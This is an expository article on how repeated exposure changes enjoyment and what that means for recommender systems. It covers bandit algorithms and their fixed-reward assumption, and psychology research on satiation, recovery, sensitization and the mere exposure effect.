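# Satiation and Sensitization in Recommendation: How Repeated Exposure Changes What People Enjoy

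## Recommendation as repeated choice with fixed rewards

A recommender system is software that chooses what to suggest to a person next, such as a song, film or product, usually by learning from how people responded to earlier suggestions. Much of the theory behind these systems assumes that a person's taste is fixed and that the software gradually measures it. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied how repetition changes enjoyment since at least the 1960s. If they are right, a system that keeps suggesting the same thing changes the taste it is measuring.

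Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, describe a diner who is happy with a recommended restaurant the first time but enjoys it less as the same recommendation keeps coming back. This fall in enjoyment from repeated exposure is called satiation. It usually reverses with time away, which is called recovery. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give the example of a song that brings less pleasure with each consecutive listen. After the listener plays other music for a while, their enjoyment of the song rises back towards its starting level.

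Repetition can also increase enjoyment. The diner might like the restaurant better on the third visit, having worked out what to order. Recommendation researchers often call this sensitization, meaning a rise in response caused by repeated exposure. Psychologists use the word more strictly, for a heightened state of responsiveness, so not every case of coming to like a restaurant more would qualify.

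### The bandit model

The standard mathematical model of learning by recommending is the multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out differently. In the basic version described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), an algorithm has $K$ options, called arms, and $T$ rounds. In each round it picks one arm and receives a number called the reward, but doesn't observe what rewards the other arms would have given. For a recommender, an arm is an item or a category of items. The reward might be a rating, a completed listen, or 1 if the person follows the recommendation and 0 if not. A policy is the rule for choosing the next arm based on the history so far.

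The central difficulty is that the system sees only the reward of the arm it chooses. A music service that always plays the song that has done best so far never finds out whether the listener would prefer another one. Trying arms to learn about them is called exploration, and choosing the arm that currently looks best is called exploitation. The system can usually do only one of these in a given round.

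Regret measures how well a policy handles this trade. Write $\mu(a)$ for the mean reward of arm $a$, $\mu^*$ for the highest of these means, and $a_t$ for the arm played in round $t$. Then

$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

Suppose a listener's mean ratings for three songs are 8, 6 and 5. Over 100 rounds, always playing the first song earns 800 on average. A policy that plays the first song 80 times and the others 10 times each earns 10 × 2 + 10 × 3 = 50 less, and this shortfall is its regret. Theorists mostly care about how regret grows with the number of rounds, $T$. If regret grows in proportion to $T$ ("linear" regret), the policy keeps losing at the same rate, whereas if it grows more slowly, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

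In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, Robbins (1952) posed the problem with two coins of unknown bias and a dollar for every head. A player who picks a coin at random and sticks to it can earn up to 50 cents less per toss, on average, than one who always tosses the better coin. Staying with a coin after heads and switching after tails cuts the worst long-run shortfall to about 17.2 cents per toss. Robbins then gave a rule that brings the shortfall per toss toward zero. The player tosses each coin in certain rounds fixed in advance, which become increasingly rare, and in all other rounds tosses the coin with the higher average so far.

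### Four ways of choosing

Four algorithms recur throughout the literature on recommendation.

*Explore-then-commit* plays every arm $N$ times, then plays the arm with the highest average reward in all remaining rounds. If $N is too small, the algorithm may choose the wrong arm, and if it is too large, the algorithm wastes rounds on poor arms. Slivkins shows how to balance the two when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Exploration adds regret on the order of $N$, while each later round can add regret on the order of $\sqrt{\log T / N}$. Setting $N$ near $T^{2/3}$ makes the total regret from the two phases roughly equal, and overall regret then grows as $T^{2/3}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

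*Epsilon-greedy* spreads its exploration out over the rounds. It tries each arm once, and then in each round it picks a random arm with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks the arm with the highest average reward so far. The random picks matter because a purely greedy rule can underestimate the best arm after one unlucky reward and never play it again, as *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) points out. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks at the right speed, the regret again grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$. If $\varepsilon$ is constant, the share of random picks doesn't shrink, and the regret can be linear.

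*Upper confidence bound* (UCB) adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average and plays the arm with the largest total. In the original version the bonus is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n}},$$

where $t$ is the current round and $n$ is the number of times the algorithm has played that arm. At round 100, a song with an average reward of 0.6 over 50 plays gets a bonus of 0.43, for a total of 1.03. A song with an average of 0.5 over 10 plays gets a bonus of 0.96 and a total of 1.46, so UCB plays the second song despite its lower average. More plays raise $n$ and shrink the bonus, and eventually the song has to earn its place on its average alone. Regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{KT \log T}$, close to the $\sqrt{KT}$ rate that no algorithm can beat in the worst case.

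*Thompson sampling* keeps a probability distribution for each arm that represents what it has learned about the arm's rewards. In each round it draws one value from every arm's distribution, plays the arm with the highest draw, and updates that arm's distribution with the new reward. An arm with few plays has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces a high draw. In the version Leqi and colleagues field-tested, each arm starts with a count of one for each of nine possible ratings, and each reader rating adds one to the matching count.

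All four summarize each arm with a running average or a set of counts that weights rewards from every round equally. That makes sense if the arm has stayed the same.

### The fixed-reward assumption

The usual guarantees for these algorithms make that condition explicit. Each arm $a$ has a single probability distribution $D_a$, and every time the algorithm plays $a$, the reward is a fresh, independent draw from $D_a$. If $H_{t-1}$ stands for everything that happened before round $t$, then

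$$r_t \mid (a_t = a,\ H_{t-1}) \sim D_a \quad \text{for every round } t \text{ and every history } H_{t-1}.$$

Individual rewards can still vary, so a listener might rate a song 7 today and 5 tomorrow, but both ratings must come from the same distribution. The song's mean rating has to be the same on the first play and the fiftieth, and the same after a week's break as right after ten songs by the same band.

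For the proofs, Slivkins finds it useful to picture a tape for each arm, with all the arm's rewards already filled in. Each time the algorithm plays the arm, it takes the number in the next cell. The numbers don't depend on when the algorithm plays the arm or what it plays in between. This picture does not hold under satiation, because playing the arm lowers the numbers in the cells that follow.

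Assuming fixed mean rewards also justifies the benchmark used to measure regret. If mean rewards never change, no schedule can beat playing the best arm every round, on average. If an arm's reward falls with use and recovers with rest, a varied schedule may earn more than any single arm, so a policy could match the best single arm and still recommend badly. Khosravi, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits*, therefore compare their algorithms with the best possible sequence of arms, a considerably harder target.

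Fixed rewards were a sensible starting point for Robbins, whose examples included coins, manufacturing processes, varieties of seed and medical treatments. Tossing a coin doesn't change its bias. In a medical trial, each treatment goes to a new patient, and Slivkins explicitly makes the idealized assumption that patients arrive independently from one fixed population. The textbook news site also shows its headline to a new visitor each round. The same arm can be chosen repeatedly in all these settings without anyone experiencing the repetition, whereas a listener receiving a fiftieth recommendation from a music service has experienced the earlier ones. Rewards can change in medicine too, since patients can become more resistant to an antibiotic, as Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020) mention in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*. When Leqi and colleagues tested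 the assumption of fixed rewards on people reading comic strips, average ratings for some series depended on the order of the strips.

Many working recommenders are predictors trained on a large pool of past purchases, ratings or clicks, rather than bandits. A common type, matrix factorization, gives each person and each item a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. In its basic form, the predicted rating is the same whether the person has never had the item or has had it forty times. Leqi and colleagues therefore count stable preferences as an assumption of both these predictors and classical bandits.

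Giving a recommender more information can relax the assumption of fixed rewards, but often doesn't. Contextual bandits use information such as the user's location or device to choose items, but according to *A Hidden Markov Restless Multi-armed Bandit Model for Playout Recommendation Systems* (2017), typical ones still assume that the user's interests don't depend on recent recommendations. Sequential recommenders predict the next item from a person's history in time order, which gives them the data needed to detect repetition. However, *Modeling User Fatigue for Sequential Recommendation* (2024) found little existing work on how fatigue affects users' interests.

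### Three kinds of change

Rewards can change for several reasons, and a falling average doesn't show which one caused it. Seznec and colleagues write the mean reward of arm $i$ as $\mu_i(t, n)$, where $t$ is the time and $n$ is the number of earlier plays. The fixed-reward assumption is that this mean depends on neither $t$ nor $n$.

When outside causes change an arm's rewards, the mean depends on $t$, and bandit theorists call the arm restless. A news story, for example, goes stale by the end of the week whether or not the site showed it to anyone. When the recommendations themselves cause the change, as when a listener gets bored with a genre that a service plays repeatedly, the mean depends on $n$. Theorists call an arm rested if its rewards change only when the algorithm plays it. Satiation with recovery doesn't quite fit either label, because a song the listener has tired of becomes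 more enjoyable while the system isn't playing it, but the listener tired of it only because of the earlier plays.

This distinction affects which song to play first. Suppose a topical song loses appeal every day, while an old favourite loses appeal only when played. Playing the topical song first can be the better choice even if the favourite is currently more enjoyable, because the favourite loses nothing by waiting. Whether it is better depends on how far the favourite's appeal would fall with use, which isn't known in advance. Seznec and colleagues prove that with one rested arm and one restless arm, any learning policy has some problem on which it loses at least about $T/8$ against the best possible sequence, even without noise in the rewards. This is a worst-case result for arms that never recover, so it doesn't show that learning must fail on real playlists. The difficulty also depends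 on mixing the two sorts of arm. When all the arms are rested, or all are restless, and rewards only ever fall, an algorithm in the same paper achieves near-optimal regret without prior information about which case applies.

General tiredness within a session is a separate effect. After three hours, a listener may rate everything lower, and changing genre won't help. Researchers build this distinction into their definition of habituation, the decline of a response to a repeated stimulus. The standard 2009 definition, which *Habituation to pain* quotes, excludes declines caused by tired senses or muscles.

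To tell habituation from fatigue, experimenters change the stimulus. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes rats that could switch on a light at the front of a test chamber. Their responding fell over the first half hour. When the same response switched on a light at the rear instead, responding rose above its baseline level, which fatigue alone would not explain. A recommender that plays only one genre all evening cannot separate the two causes, but it could run the same check by including an item from another genre late in the session. If the user rates that item as highly as usual, the earlier drop in ratings was specific to the first genre.

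The system can still cause a fall in rewards across every arm. In the model of Khosravi and colleagues, each user has a single hidden state, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the chance of a click on any item. Clickbait may get a click now but lower that number, which makes the user less likely to click on anything shown afterwards.

### What repeats, and what the person does with it

An arm can represent one song or a whole genre. The difference matters because fifty plays of a genre may be fifty different recordings, and a listener can be sick of one hit but still enjoy the genre. In the comic-strip test, each arm was a series that showed a new strip every time, so the test was of repeating a category. With category arms, a rating may also fall simply because the next item is worse than the last. *Modeling User Fatigue* treats similarity as the underlying quantity, so that expected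 fatigue increases the more a new item resembles what the user has already had. On this view, counting repeats of the exact item or its category is a coarse way to measure similarity.

Being shown an item also differs from consuming it. Someone who sees a film's poster on their home screen every evening for a month has been exposed to it thirty times but may never have watched the film. They may well have stopped noticing the poster, but a person is unlikely to have tired of a film they haven't seen. Advertising shows that exposure alone can matter. Khosravi and colleagues build on experiments at Google in which the quality of the ads users had already seen changed how readily they clicked on later ones. This effect is called ad blindness when clicking falls and ad sightedness when it rises.

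The choice of reward determines which of these an algorithm learns about. A click comes before consumption and records a decision to try something, while a rating comes afterwards and reflects enjoyment more closely. A song could lose clicks and still please everyone who plays it. The records are also incomplete. Leqi and colleagues note in the 2021 paper that the records depend on what the system showed, and that people with strong opinions are more likely to leave reviews. The records also contain no explicit signal of fatigue, so a skipped song might mean boredom, a poor match, or an interruption.

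## Why enjoyment falls with repetition

Psychologists call the fall in pleasure that comes with repetition hedonic decline, which means much the same as satiation. *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline* (Galak and Redden, 2018) reviews the research and sorts the causes into three classes: feedback from the body, changes in perception, and people's reflection on how much they have already had. The cause matters for recommendation because it affects which other items lose their appeal along with the repeated one, and what will restore that appeal.

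Researchers usually give people the same thing many times and ask them to rate their enjoyment after each exposure. Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman played people a 45-second sample of a favourite song 15 times in quick succession. *Is variety the spice of life?* (Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein, 2011) reports that enjoyment had clearly dropped by about the sixth play. Researchers often fit a straight line to each person's ratings, so that a negative slope means declining enjoyment. They may also ask for one overall rating at the end, or how much the person would pay for more. Some food studies record only how much people eat or what they choose. *Desire over Time* (Redden, 2015) counts these as weaker evidence, since people stop eating for reasons other than reduced enjoyment.

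Most laboratory exposures are very short. All 15 plays of that song clip take just over 11 minutes, and other well-known experiments use a three-minute nature film or a six-minute dance video. People use a music service for months and can skip songs. The experiments are good evidence that repetition itself lowers enjoyment, because the researchers control what people hear and see, but they can't show how fast a subscriber tires of a song that comes up twice a week.

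### Body, perception and reflection

Bodily feedback is the explanation most people think of first. The first sip of lemonade on a hot day is delicious because the drinker is thirsty, and some of the pleasure fades as the thirst does. After eating, the signal may be leptin, a hormone that makes reward areas of the brain less responsive. Redden estimates that bodily feedback from food takes perhaps 15 to 30 minutes to build up.

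Even with food, fullness only partly explains why enjoyment falls with repetition. In a 1984 experiment by Rolls and colleagues, people ate over 40% more at a four-course meal when each course was a different food than when all four were the same. If only a full stomach stopped people eating, changing the food should have made little difference. Liking for a food can also drop within a couple of minutes, too soon for digestion to be the cause, and the size of the drop depends little on the food's calories. Songs and films don't fill the stomach, so enjoyment of them must fall mainly because of perception or reflection.

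Repetition can change perception in two ways. One is adaptation, in which the senses adjust to a stimulus, so a later sip of lemonade tastes less sweet. The other is habituation, one half of the dual-process theory of repeated stimulation, in which people pay less attention to something that stays the same. To measure how enjoyment of a food declines, researchers have people taste and rate several foods, eat one of them until they choose to stop, and then rate them all again. Liking falls much more for the food they ate than for the others. The effect peaks a couple of minutes after eating and shrinks very little over the next hour.

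With food, at least, being shown something repeatedly may satiate people even if they don't consume it. In *Satiation from sensory simulation*, Larson, Redden and Elder found that people who rated pictures of food 60 times were afterwards more satiated on a similar-tasting food than people who rated them 20 times. The researchers think that considering a food makes people imagine its taste, and that the imagined taste is enough to satiate them.

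When people reflect on how much of something they have had, believing it was a lot can reduce their enjoyment. Redden and Galak tested this by having participants look at a photograph of a beach for five minutes, then mark on a scale how often they had seen it. The researchers chose the scale's endpoints so that a typical answer fell near the top for some participants and near the bottom for others. Those whose answers fell near the top enjoyed the photo less the next time. Everyone had seen it for equally long, so sensory fatigue can't explain the difference.

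How much enjoyment falls also depends on whether successive units grow or shrink. In *Multi-Unit Consumption Structure and Its Influence on Hedonic Decline*, Kim (2023) compared growing sequences, such as songs of three, four and five minutes, with shrinking sequences of the same total length. Across five experiments and an archival study, enjoyment fell less when the units shrank. Kim argues that people judge each unit against the one before, so a shorter song after a longer one feels like a small amount. The effect weakened when people had an outside reference for how much they were consuming.

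### Pace and interruptions

In 2011, Galak and colleagues tested how pace affects enjoyment. They asked 106 people to each pick three favourites from a list of 21 songs. Each person then heard nine plays, either all of their top choice or a random mix of the three. Some heard the songs back to back, while others waited a minute between plays. People enjoyed the mix more when the songs played back to back, but enjoyed the single song more when they had to wait.

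The ratings during the session fit this result. When the favourite played back to back, the average slope of its ratings was −3.00. With one-minute gaps it was −0.58, which the researchers could not distinguish from no decline. The paper calls these standardized coefficients, but a standardized slope with one predictor can't fall below −1, so the figures are probably points per play on the 101-point rating scale. If so, the favourite lost about 24 points over nine plays without gaps and about 5 points with gaps.

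The groups were small, and only 20 people heard a single song back to back. People who didn't have to wait between plays enjoyed the session more overall. Unlike this experiment, a recommender can fill the gap with another song.

People don't seem to find the most enjoyable pace by themselves. In *Slow Down! Insensitivity to Rate of Consumption Leads to Avoidable Satiation*, Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2013) found that people went through a favourite snack or an enjoyable video game too quickly, and tired of it sooner than they would have at a slower pace. Participants didn't appreciate that longer breaks slow satiation. So playing a new album six times in a day shows that a user likes it now, but not that this pace will give them the most enjoyment.

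Interruptions work in a similar way. Nelson and Meyvis (2008) found that people enjoyed a massage more when it had breaks in it, although they would have chosen no breaks. In *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, Nelson, Meyvis and Galak (2009) showed 87 students an episode of the sitcom *Taxi* with or without the advertisements from its broadcast. The students who saw the advertisements liked the show more, but a separate group who only read a description predicted the opposite.

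| What people watched | Interruption | Rating without interruption | Rating with interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Taxi*, compared with another sitcom (−5 to +5) | Broadcast advertisements | −0.90 | 0.92 |
| Animated sword fight, compared with another clip (1 to 7) | One advertisement, liked about as much as the clip | 4.47 | 5.38 |
| Duck documentary (1 to 9) | Two advertisements | 3.54 | 4.13 |
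| Two nature films (1 to 9) | Each film interrupted the other | 4.62 | 5.20 |
| Dance video that people tired of quickly (1 to 9) | Two advertisements | 3.41 | 5.35 |
| Dance video that people hardly tired of (1 to 9) | Two advertisements | 5.38 | 5.15 |

Advertising breaks can make a program more enjoyable, and apparently not just because the program looks good next to the advertisements. In the duck documentary experiment, everyone saw the same two advertisements, either before and after the film or in the middle of it. Viewers who watched without a break rated the first half 4.06 and the second half 3.53. Viewers with breaks rated them 4.14 and 3.94, a difference small enough to be chance. The experiment closest to what a recommender does had no advertisements. Some people watched a film about bison and then one about deserts, while others watched half of each and then the remaining halves.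 The people who switched between films enjoyed them more.

Nelson and colleagues tested six Bollywood dance videos and kept the two that people tired of fastest and slowest. Interruptions increased enjoyment only for the one people tired of fastest, as expected if they work by disrupting satiation. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because some comparisons barely reach statistical significance (p = .043 for the ducks and .041 for the paired films). The benefit may also depend on age. In an online sample, people aged 35 and under liked the sword fight more with an advertisement in it, while older people liked it more without one.

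### Similar items and how people group them

When repetition makes people enjoy an item less, they also tend to enjoy items that share its features less. People who have just eaten a food lose some of their liking for foods with the same flavour, texture, shape or smell. The feature that matters most is hard to guess in advance. Shoppers switch between flavours of chips more than between brands, which suggests that they tire of flavours. With bread, though, shared hardness produced more satiation than shared flavour. People even tire somewhat of the colour of the M&M's they have been eating, though every colour tastes the same. A recommender that spaces out similar items therefore needs to know which shared feature causes the satiation. A listener could be tired of a singer's voice, a tempo or a whole genre, and the best next song would be different in each case.

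How quickly enjoyment falls also depends on how people categorize what they consume. In *Reducing Satiation*, Redden (2008) gave people jelly beans under either specific labels, such as "cherry" and "orange", or the general label "jelly bean". Everyone ate the same assortment, but enjoyment declined more slowly for people who saw the specific labels. Redden's explanation is that specific labels draw attention to the differences between jelly beans. Enjoyment of photographs also declined more slowly when they had labels such as "bird" and "beach" instead of "nature". A playlist's title could plausibly have a similar effect, changing how much people enjoy the same songs. The service's record of what it played would be identical in either case.

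### How enjoyment comes back

Research on habituation gives two reasons why something can feel fresh again. One is spontaneous recovery, in which the response returns after time away. The other is dishabituation, in which exposure to a different stimulus restores the response. During a commercial break, time passes and something else is on the screen, so the television experiments can't separate the two effects. Satiation also depends partly on memory. People with amnesia show less of it than others, presumably because they don't remember what they have already had.

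Estimates of how long recovery takes vary widely. Redden cites a study in which people ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks and showed no satiation, so a week was apparently long enough. Recovery took much longer for a song in one experiment from *Variety Amnesia*, by Galak, Redden and Kruger (2009), in which people listened to the chorus of a favourite song 20 times in a row and came to enjoy it far less. When they returned three weeks later, half listed the television shows they had seen since the first session, and half listed the musicians they had heard.

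The people who listed television shows were still as tired of the song as before. *Sick of the same old thing?* (2009), a University of Minnesota press release about the research, reports that some of them were angry that the study had ruined a song they liked. The people who listed musicians had almost fully recovered. The television group had presumably also heard plenty of other music during those three weeks, but without a reminder it didn't help them recover. So a recommender that plays a varied mix between two plays of a song may produce less recovery than expected if the listener doesn't notice the variety.

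The breaks in the two song experiments came at different points, which explains why their results look inconsistent. In one, one-minute breaks between plays stopped satiation from building up and nearly eliminated the decline. In the other, a three-week break came after 20 unbroken plays had already spoiled the song, and it failed to undo the decline. The weekly macaroni is also an example of preventing satiation rather than reversing it. The comparison is loose because the studies used different stimuli and measures, but it suggests that spacing out a favourite from the start works better than overplaying it and then resting it.

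### Different people, different curves

An average decline can hide large differences between people. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* (Galak, Kim and Redden, 2022) found three patterns over repeated exposure. Enjoyment stayed flat for some people, declined steadily for others, and dropped soon after the start for a third group.

Suppose three listeners all rate a song 80 on the first play. Over four plays, the first listener's ratings stay at 80, the second's fall steadily (80, 70, 60, 50), and the third's drop early and then level off (80, 50, 45, 45). The average falls smoothly (80, 67, 62, 58) but matches none of the three. A recommender that fitted this average to everyone would rest the song too soon for the first listener and too late for the third. To treat them differently, it would have to tell them apart from very few ratings, and their first ratings are identical.

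Age may account for some of the variation. Redden cites research in which people between 45 and 60 became satiated after eating, but no more with the food they had eaten than with other foods. Switching to something else would help such people less. Attention also matters. People who score high on self-control tire faster of a candy bar than of raisins, apparently because they keep closer track of how much candy they have eaten.

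### Satiation as a decaying stock

Marketing researchers and economists have tried to model satiation mathematically, partly to explain why people don't always buy their favourite product. *A Dynamic Attribute Satiation Model of Variety Seeking Behavior* quotes a diary in which one person drank a Coke on Monday and Tuesday and a Dr. Pepper on Wednesday. A model with fixed tastes has to treat the Dr. Pepper as random. In McAlister's 1982 model, every drink adds to a running total for each of its attributes, and each person has an ideal amount of each attribute. After two Cokes, the person may have had enough of what Coke supplies but too little of something Dr. Pepper has more of. McAlister fitted the model to a collection of such diaries, and it predicted people's choices better than a model that ignored their earlier choices.

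Baucells and Sarin (2007) set out a simpler version in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, with a single stock of past consumption. Let $y_t$ be the stock at the start of period $t$ and $x_t$ the amount a person consumes in that period. The enjoyment from $x_t$ is

$$v(y_t + x_t) - v(y_t),$$

where $v$ is a function with diminishing returns. The stock then changes according to

$$y_{t+1} = \gamma\,(y_t + x_t),$$

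where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the share that carries over. A person with a large stock is already on the flat part of $v$, so another unit adds little.

For example, if $v$ is the square root and $\gamma = 0.5$, someone who starts with no stock and listens to a song once per period gets an enjoyment of 1 from the first play. That play leaves a stock of 0.5, so the second gives $\sqrt{1.5} - \sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.52. The third gives 0.46, and with continued listening, enjoyment levels off at about 0.41. If the listener instead rests the song for two periods after the third play, the next play gives 0.64, compared with 0.43 without the rest.

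The value of $\gamma$ depends on the length of a period. It approaches 1 when plays are close together and 0 when they are far apart. At 0, nothing carries over, and the model reduces to the fixed-reward assumption. Bandit researchers later adopted a related linear model. Using the model in practice also requires finding each person's starting stock and decay rate, which *Everything in Moderation*, a later paper on the same model, lists among the obstacles that had held such models back.

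Baucells and Sarin also assume that people can get used to a level of consumption, so that only consumption above that level gives pleasure or adds to the stock. They call this habituation, though psychologists use the word differently. In their model, someone used to classical music can listen to it all day without becoming satiated, while a newcomer soon has enough.

Redden argues that a running inventory can't fully explain satiation. In a stock model, two people with the same tastes and history must enjoy the next unit equally. But people who ate the same assortment of jelly beans under different labels still diverged in their enjoyment. The model also can't explain why some listeners recovered only after listing musicians. However, a recommender can see what it has played and when, but not what the listener remembers or how they group the songs. A decaying stock is therefore a reasonable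 approximation to build on, although it doesn't capture the whole mechanism.

### When people expect too much boredom

People often expect repetition to be duller than it is. *Enjoy It Again* (O'Brien, 2019) reports seven studies with 3,356 participants. In three of them, people visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game once in full. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, and others did it again. According to a summary by Chicago Booth, O'Brien's business school, enjoyment fell somewhat in some cases and not in others, but people always predicted too large a fall. The museum visitors enjoyed an immediate second visit as much as the first.

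In another study, people watched a short virtual walking tour of a city and could then rewatch it or see a new city. Ninety-two percent chose the new city, and most were willing to give up part of their payment for it, about 12% on average. O'Brien attributes the mistake to people imagining that the same experience will simply repeat, whereas someone who returns to an exhibit notices things they missed. This fits the decline in the song experiments, because there is far more left to discover on a second visit to an exhibit than on the fifteenth play of a 45-second clip.

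People also make the opposite mistake of underestimating how much their enjoyment will fall. The forecasters in the television experiments didn't foresee that viewers would enjoy the second half of an uninterrupted film less than the first. Galak and colleagues suggest that people imagine repeats as closer together than they will be, which makes them overestimate boredom when the real gaps are long. In one of their experiments, 70 students built playlists of ten pieces from a library of nine. When there were two-minute gaps between pieces, students who chose everything in advance picked more variety than students who chose as they went along, and enjoyed the result less. When there were no gaps, both groups chose similar amounts of variety. But gap length can't be the whole explanation, because O'Brien's museum visitors went round twice in a row and still enjoyed it more than the forecasters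 expected.

In a study by Kahneman and Snell, people who were going to eat an unfamiliar yogurt every day for a week expected to like it less as the week went on, but they ended up liking it more. Users of a recommender will therefore probably say yes too often when asked whether they want something new.

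## Why enjoyment can rise with repetition

Kahneman and Snell's yogurt eaters did not like their yogurt less by the end of the week, so habituation cannot be the only effect of repetition. Psychologists often explain such results by supposing that repetition starts two processes, one that lowers a response and one that raises it. The best-known version of this idea comes from research on reflexes.

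### Two processes in one response

*Habituation* (Groves and Thompson, 1970) sets out a dual-process theory based on the startle reflex of rats to sounds and the hind-leg flexion reflex of cats with severed spinal cords. On this theory, repeating a stimulus produces habituation in the nerve pathway that links the stimulus to the response. It can also produce sensitization in the *state system*, the part of the nervous system that controls how ready the animal is to respond to any stimulus. The two processes develop independently, and an observer sees only their combined effect.

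Florida State University's *Dual Process Theory (Groves and Thompson)*, a set of lecture slides, treats the response as the sum of habituation and sensitization. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. The response starts at 100, habituation lowers it by the same amount at every stimulus strength, and only sensitization varies with strength.

| Exposure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
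| Loss from habituation | 0 | 15 | 27 | 36 | 43 | 48 |
| Response to a weak stimulus (no sensitization) | 100 | 85 | 73 | 64 | 57 | 52 |
| Gain from sensitization, medium stimulus | 0 | 25 | 30 | 24 | 15 | 8 |
| Response to a medium stimulus | 100 | 110 | 103 | 88 | 72 | 60 |
| Gain from sensitization, strong stimulus | 0 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 65 | 66 |
| Response to a strong stimulus | 100 | 115 | 123 | 124 | 122 | 118 |

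The response to the weak stimulus falls from the start, the response to the medium one rises briefly and then falls, and the response to the strong one stays above its starting level throughout. The Florida State slides compare real responses to electrical stimulation at 7, 25 and 45 volts, and the response declined least at 45 volts. On the dual-process reading, the animals may have habituated just as much to the strongest stimulus, even though they appear to have learned less from it, because greater arousal hid the effect. Stronger stimuli may also weaken habituation itself, as in the curves for four stimulus strengths that *Habituation and sensitization of the monosynaptic reflex in in vitro spinal cord* (Bellardita, 2011) adapts from Groves and Thompson.

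The effect of repetition depends on the surroundings as well as the stimulus. Bellardita describes a 1974 experiment in which Davis repeatedly played rats a 110-decibel tone. The rats startled less and less when the background noise was 60 decibels, but more and more when it was 80 decibels, presumably because the louder background kept them more aroused.

Spacing mainly affects habituation, which is faster and deeper when stimuli come close together. In *Sensitization and habituation of the plantar cushion reflex in cats* (1976), the same number of stimuli produced more habituation at ten per second than at two. Sensitization appeared at intermediate rates and strengths. Habituation that develops quickly can also fade quickly. Bellardita cites work on worms that pull back when an experimenter taps their dish. Worms that felt taps 10 seconds apart or less stopped responding sooner than worms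 that felt them every 60 seconds, but they also recovered sooner.

Even a small change in the stimulus can reverse the effect of repetition. *Habituation and sensitization* (Steele, 2024) describes a study of the sucking reflex in human infants. With repeated presentations, babies sucked harder on a bottle nipple but less on a piece of rubber tubing.

### Does arousal explain why a break helps?

Because sensitization is a change in the animal's general state, it should spread from one stimulus to another. Groves and Thompson played rats 14 tones, until they had largely stopped startling, and then flashed a light before the fifteenth. The rats briefly startled more strongly than they had at the start. Groves and Thompson concluded that the light had added arousal on top of the habituation rather than undoing it. If the same holds for enjoyment, an advertisement in the middle of a television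 program might make the program more enjoyable by arousing viewers rather than by undoing their habituation to it.

Steiner and Barry (2014), in *The mechanism of dishabituation*, tested this explanation on 24 students. Each heard ten identical tones, one tone of a different pitch, and then the original tone again, with 13 to 15 seconds between tones. They measured the students' skin conductance, which rises with arousal. The response to the original tone recovered after the different tone, and general arousal also rose. However, students whose arousal rose more did not reliably show a greater recovery. The correlation was 0.21 when students had no task and 0.17 when they counted the tones.

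Steiner and Barry conclude that the odd tone disrupted habituation directly. They may be right, but with 24 people a correlation had to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. Students did respond more strongly when their arousal was higher, which fits the broader idea that a person's state amplifies their responses.

A response that rises before it falls is not proof of the dual-process theory, because other theories can produce the same curve without a separate state system. *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues, 2019) simulates a model in which a stimulus has less effect while a memory of its last appearance is still active. In one simulation, a second presentation produced only about half the peak activity of the first. But when the gap was very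 short, activity left over from one presentation added to the next, and the response rose briefly before falling.

A bigger problem with applying any of this to songs and films is that a rat that startles more at a tone isn't enjoying the tone more. Çevik (2014), in *Habituation, sensitization, and Pavlovian conditioning*, also argues that animals tend to habituate to things they see or hear at a distance and to sensitize to things that touch the body. If so, sensitization in the strict sense may be uncommon with music and video, and most of the increases in enjoyment that a recommender encounters probably have other causes.

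### The different things called sensitization

Papers on recommendation use "sensitization" loosely for several different things. Neuroscientists have a similar problem. In *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways*, Poon and Young (2006) blame much of the confusion in animal research on the lack of a consistent classification. A listener might rate a song higher on the fifth play than on the first for at least five reasons, and they lead to different predictions about what happens next.

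**Heightened arousal** is sensitization in Groves and Thompson's sense. Two signs would identify it: the song should lose its gain in enjoyment after a rest, because arousal fades by itself, and a different song played right afterwards should also get a higher rating, because arousal spreads. EBSCO's *Animal habituation and sensitization* (2023) includes both properties among the theory's assumptions. In a bandit, arousal would temporarily raise the rewards of many arms at once, whereas the general tiredness that sets in late in a long session would lower them.

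**The mere exposure effect** is people's tendency to like a stimulus more after simply encountering it several times. The psychologist Robert Zajonc named it in 1968. In one of his experiments, people who couldn't read Chinese saw Chinese-like characters up to 25 times each and then guessed how good or bad their meanings were. They guessed better meanings for the characters they had seen more often. Zajonc found the same pattern with nonsense words and photographs of faces. According to Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect*, he also drew on evidence that people use words with pleasant meanings more often and like familiar music more.

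In "mere exposure," "mere" means that the person gets no reward from the exposure and needn't do anything with the stimulus. They may not even remember it. In 1980 Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc showed people irregular octagons for a thousandth of a second each. People later did no better than chance at picking which of two shapes they had seen, but they preferred the one they had seen about 60% of the time. Grybinas, Kantner and Dobbins (2019), in *Mere exposure effect(s) in the context of explicit memory search*, say the effect appears robust even when people didn't consciously see the stimulus or weren't trying to learn it. Mere exposure therefore differs from explanations that depend on attention or enjoyment. Seeing a film's poster on a home screen could make someone like the film more even if they have never watched it.

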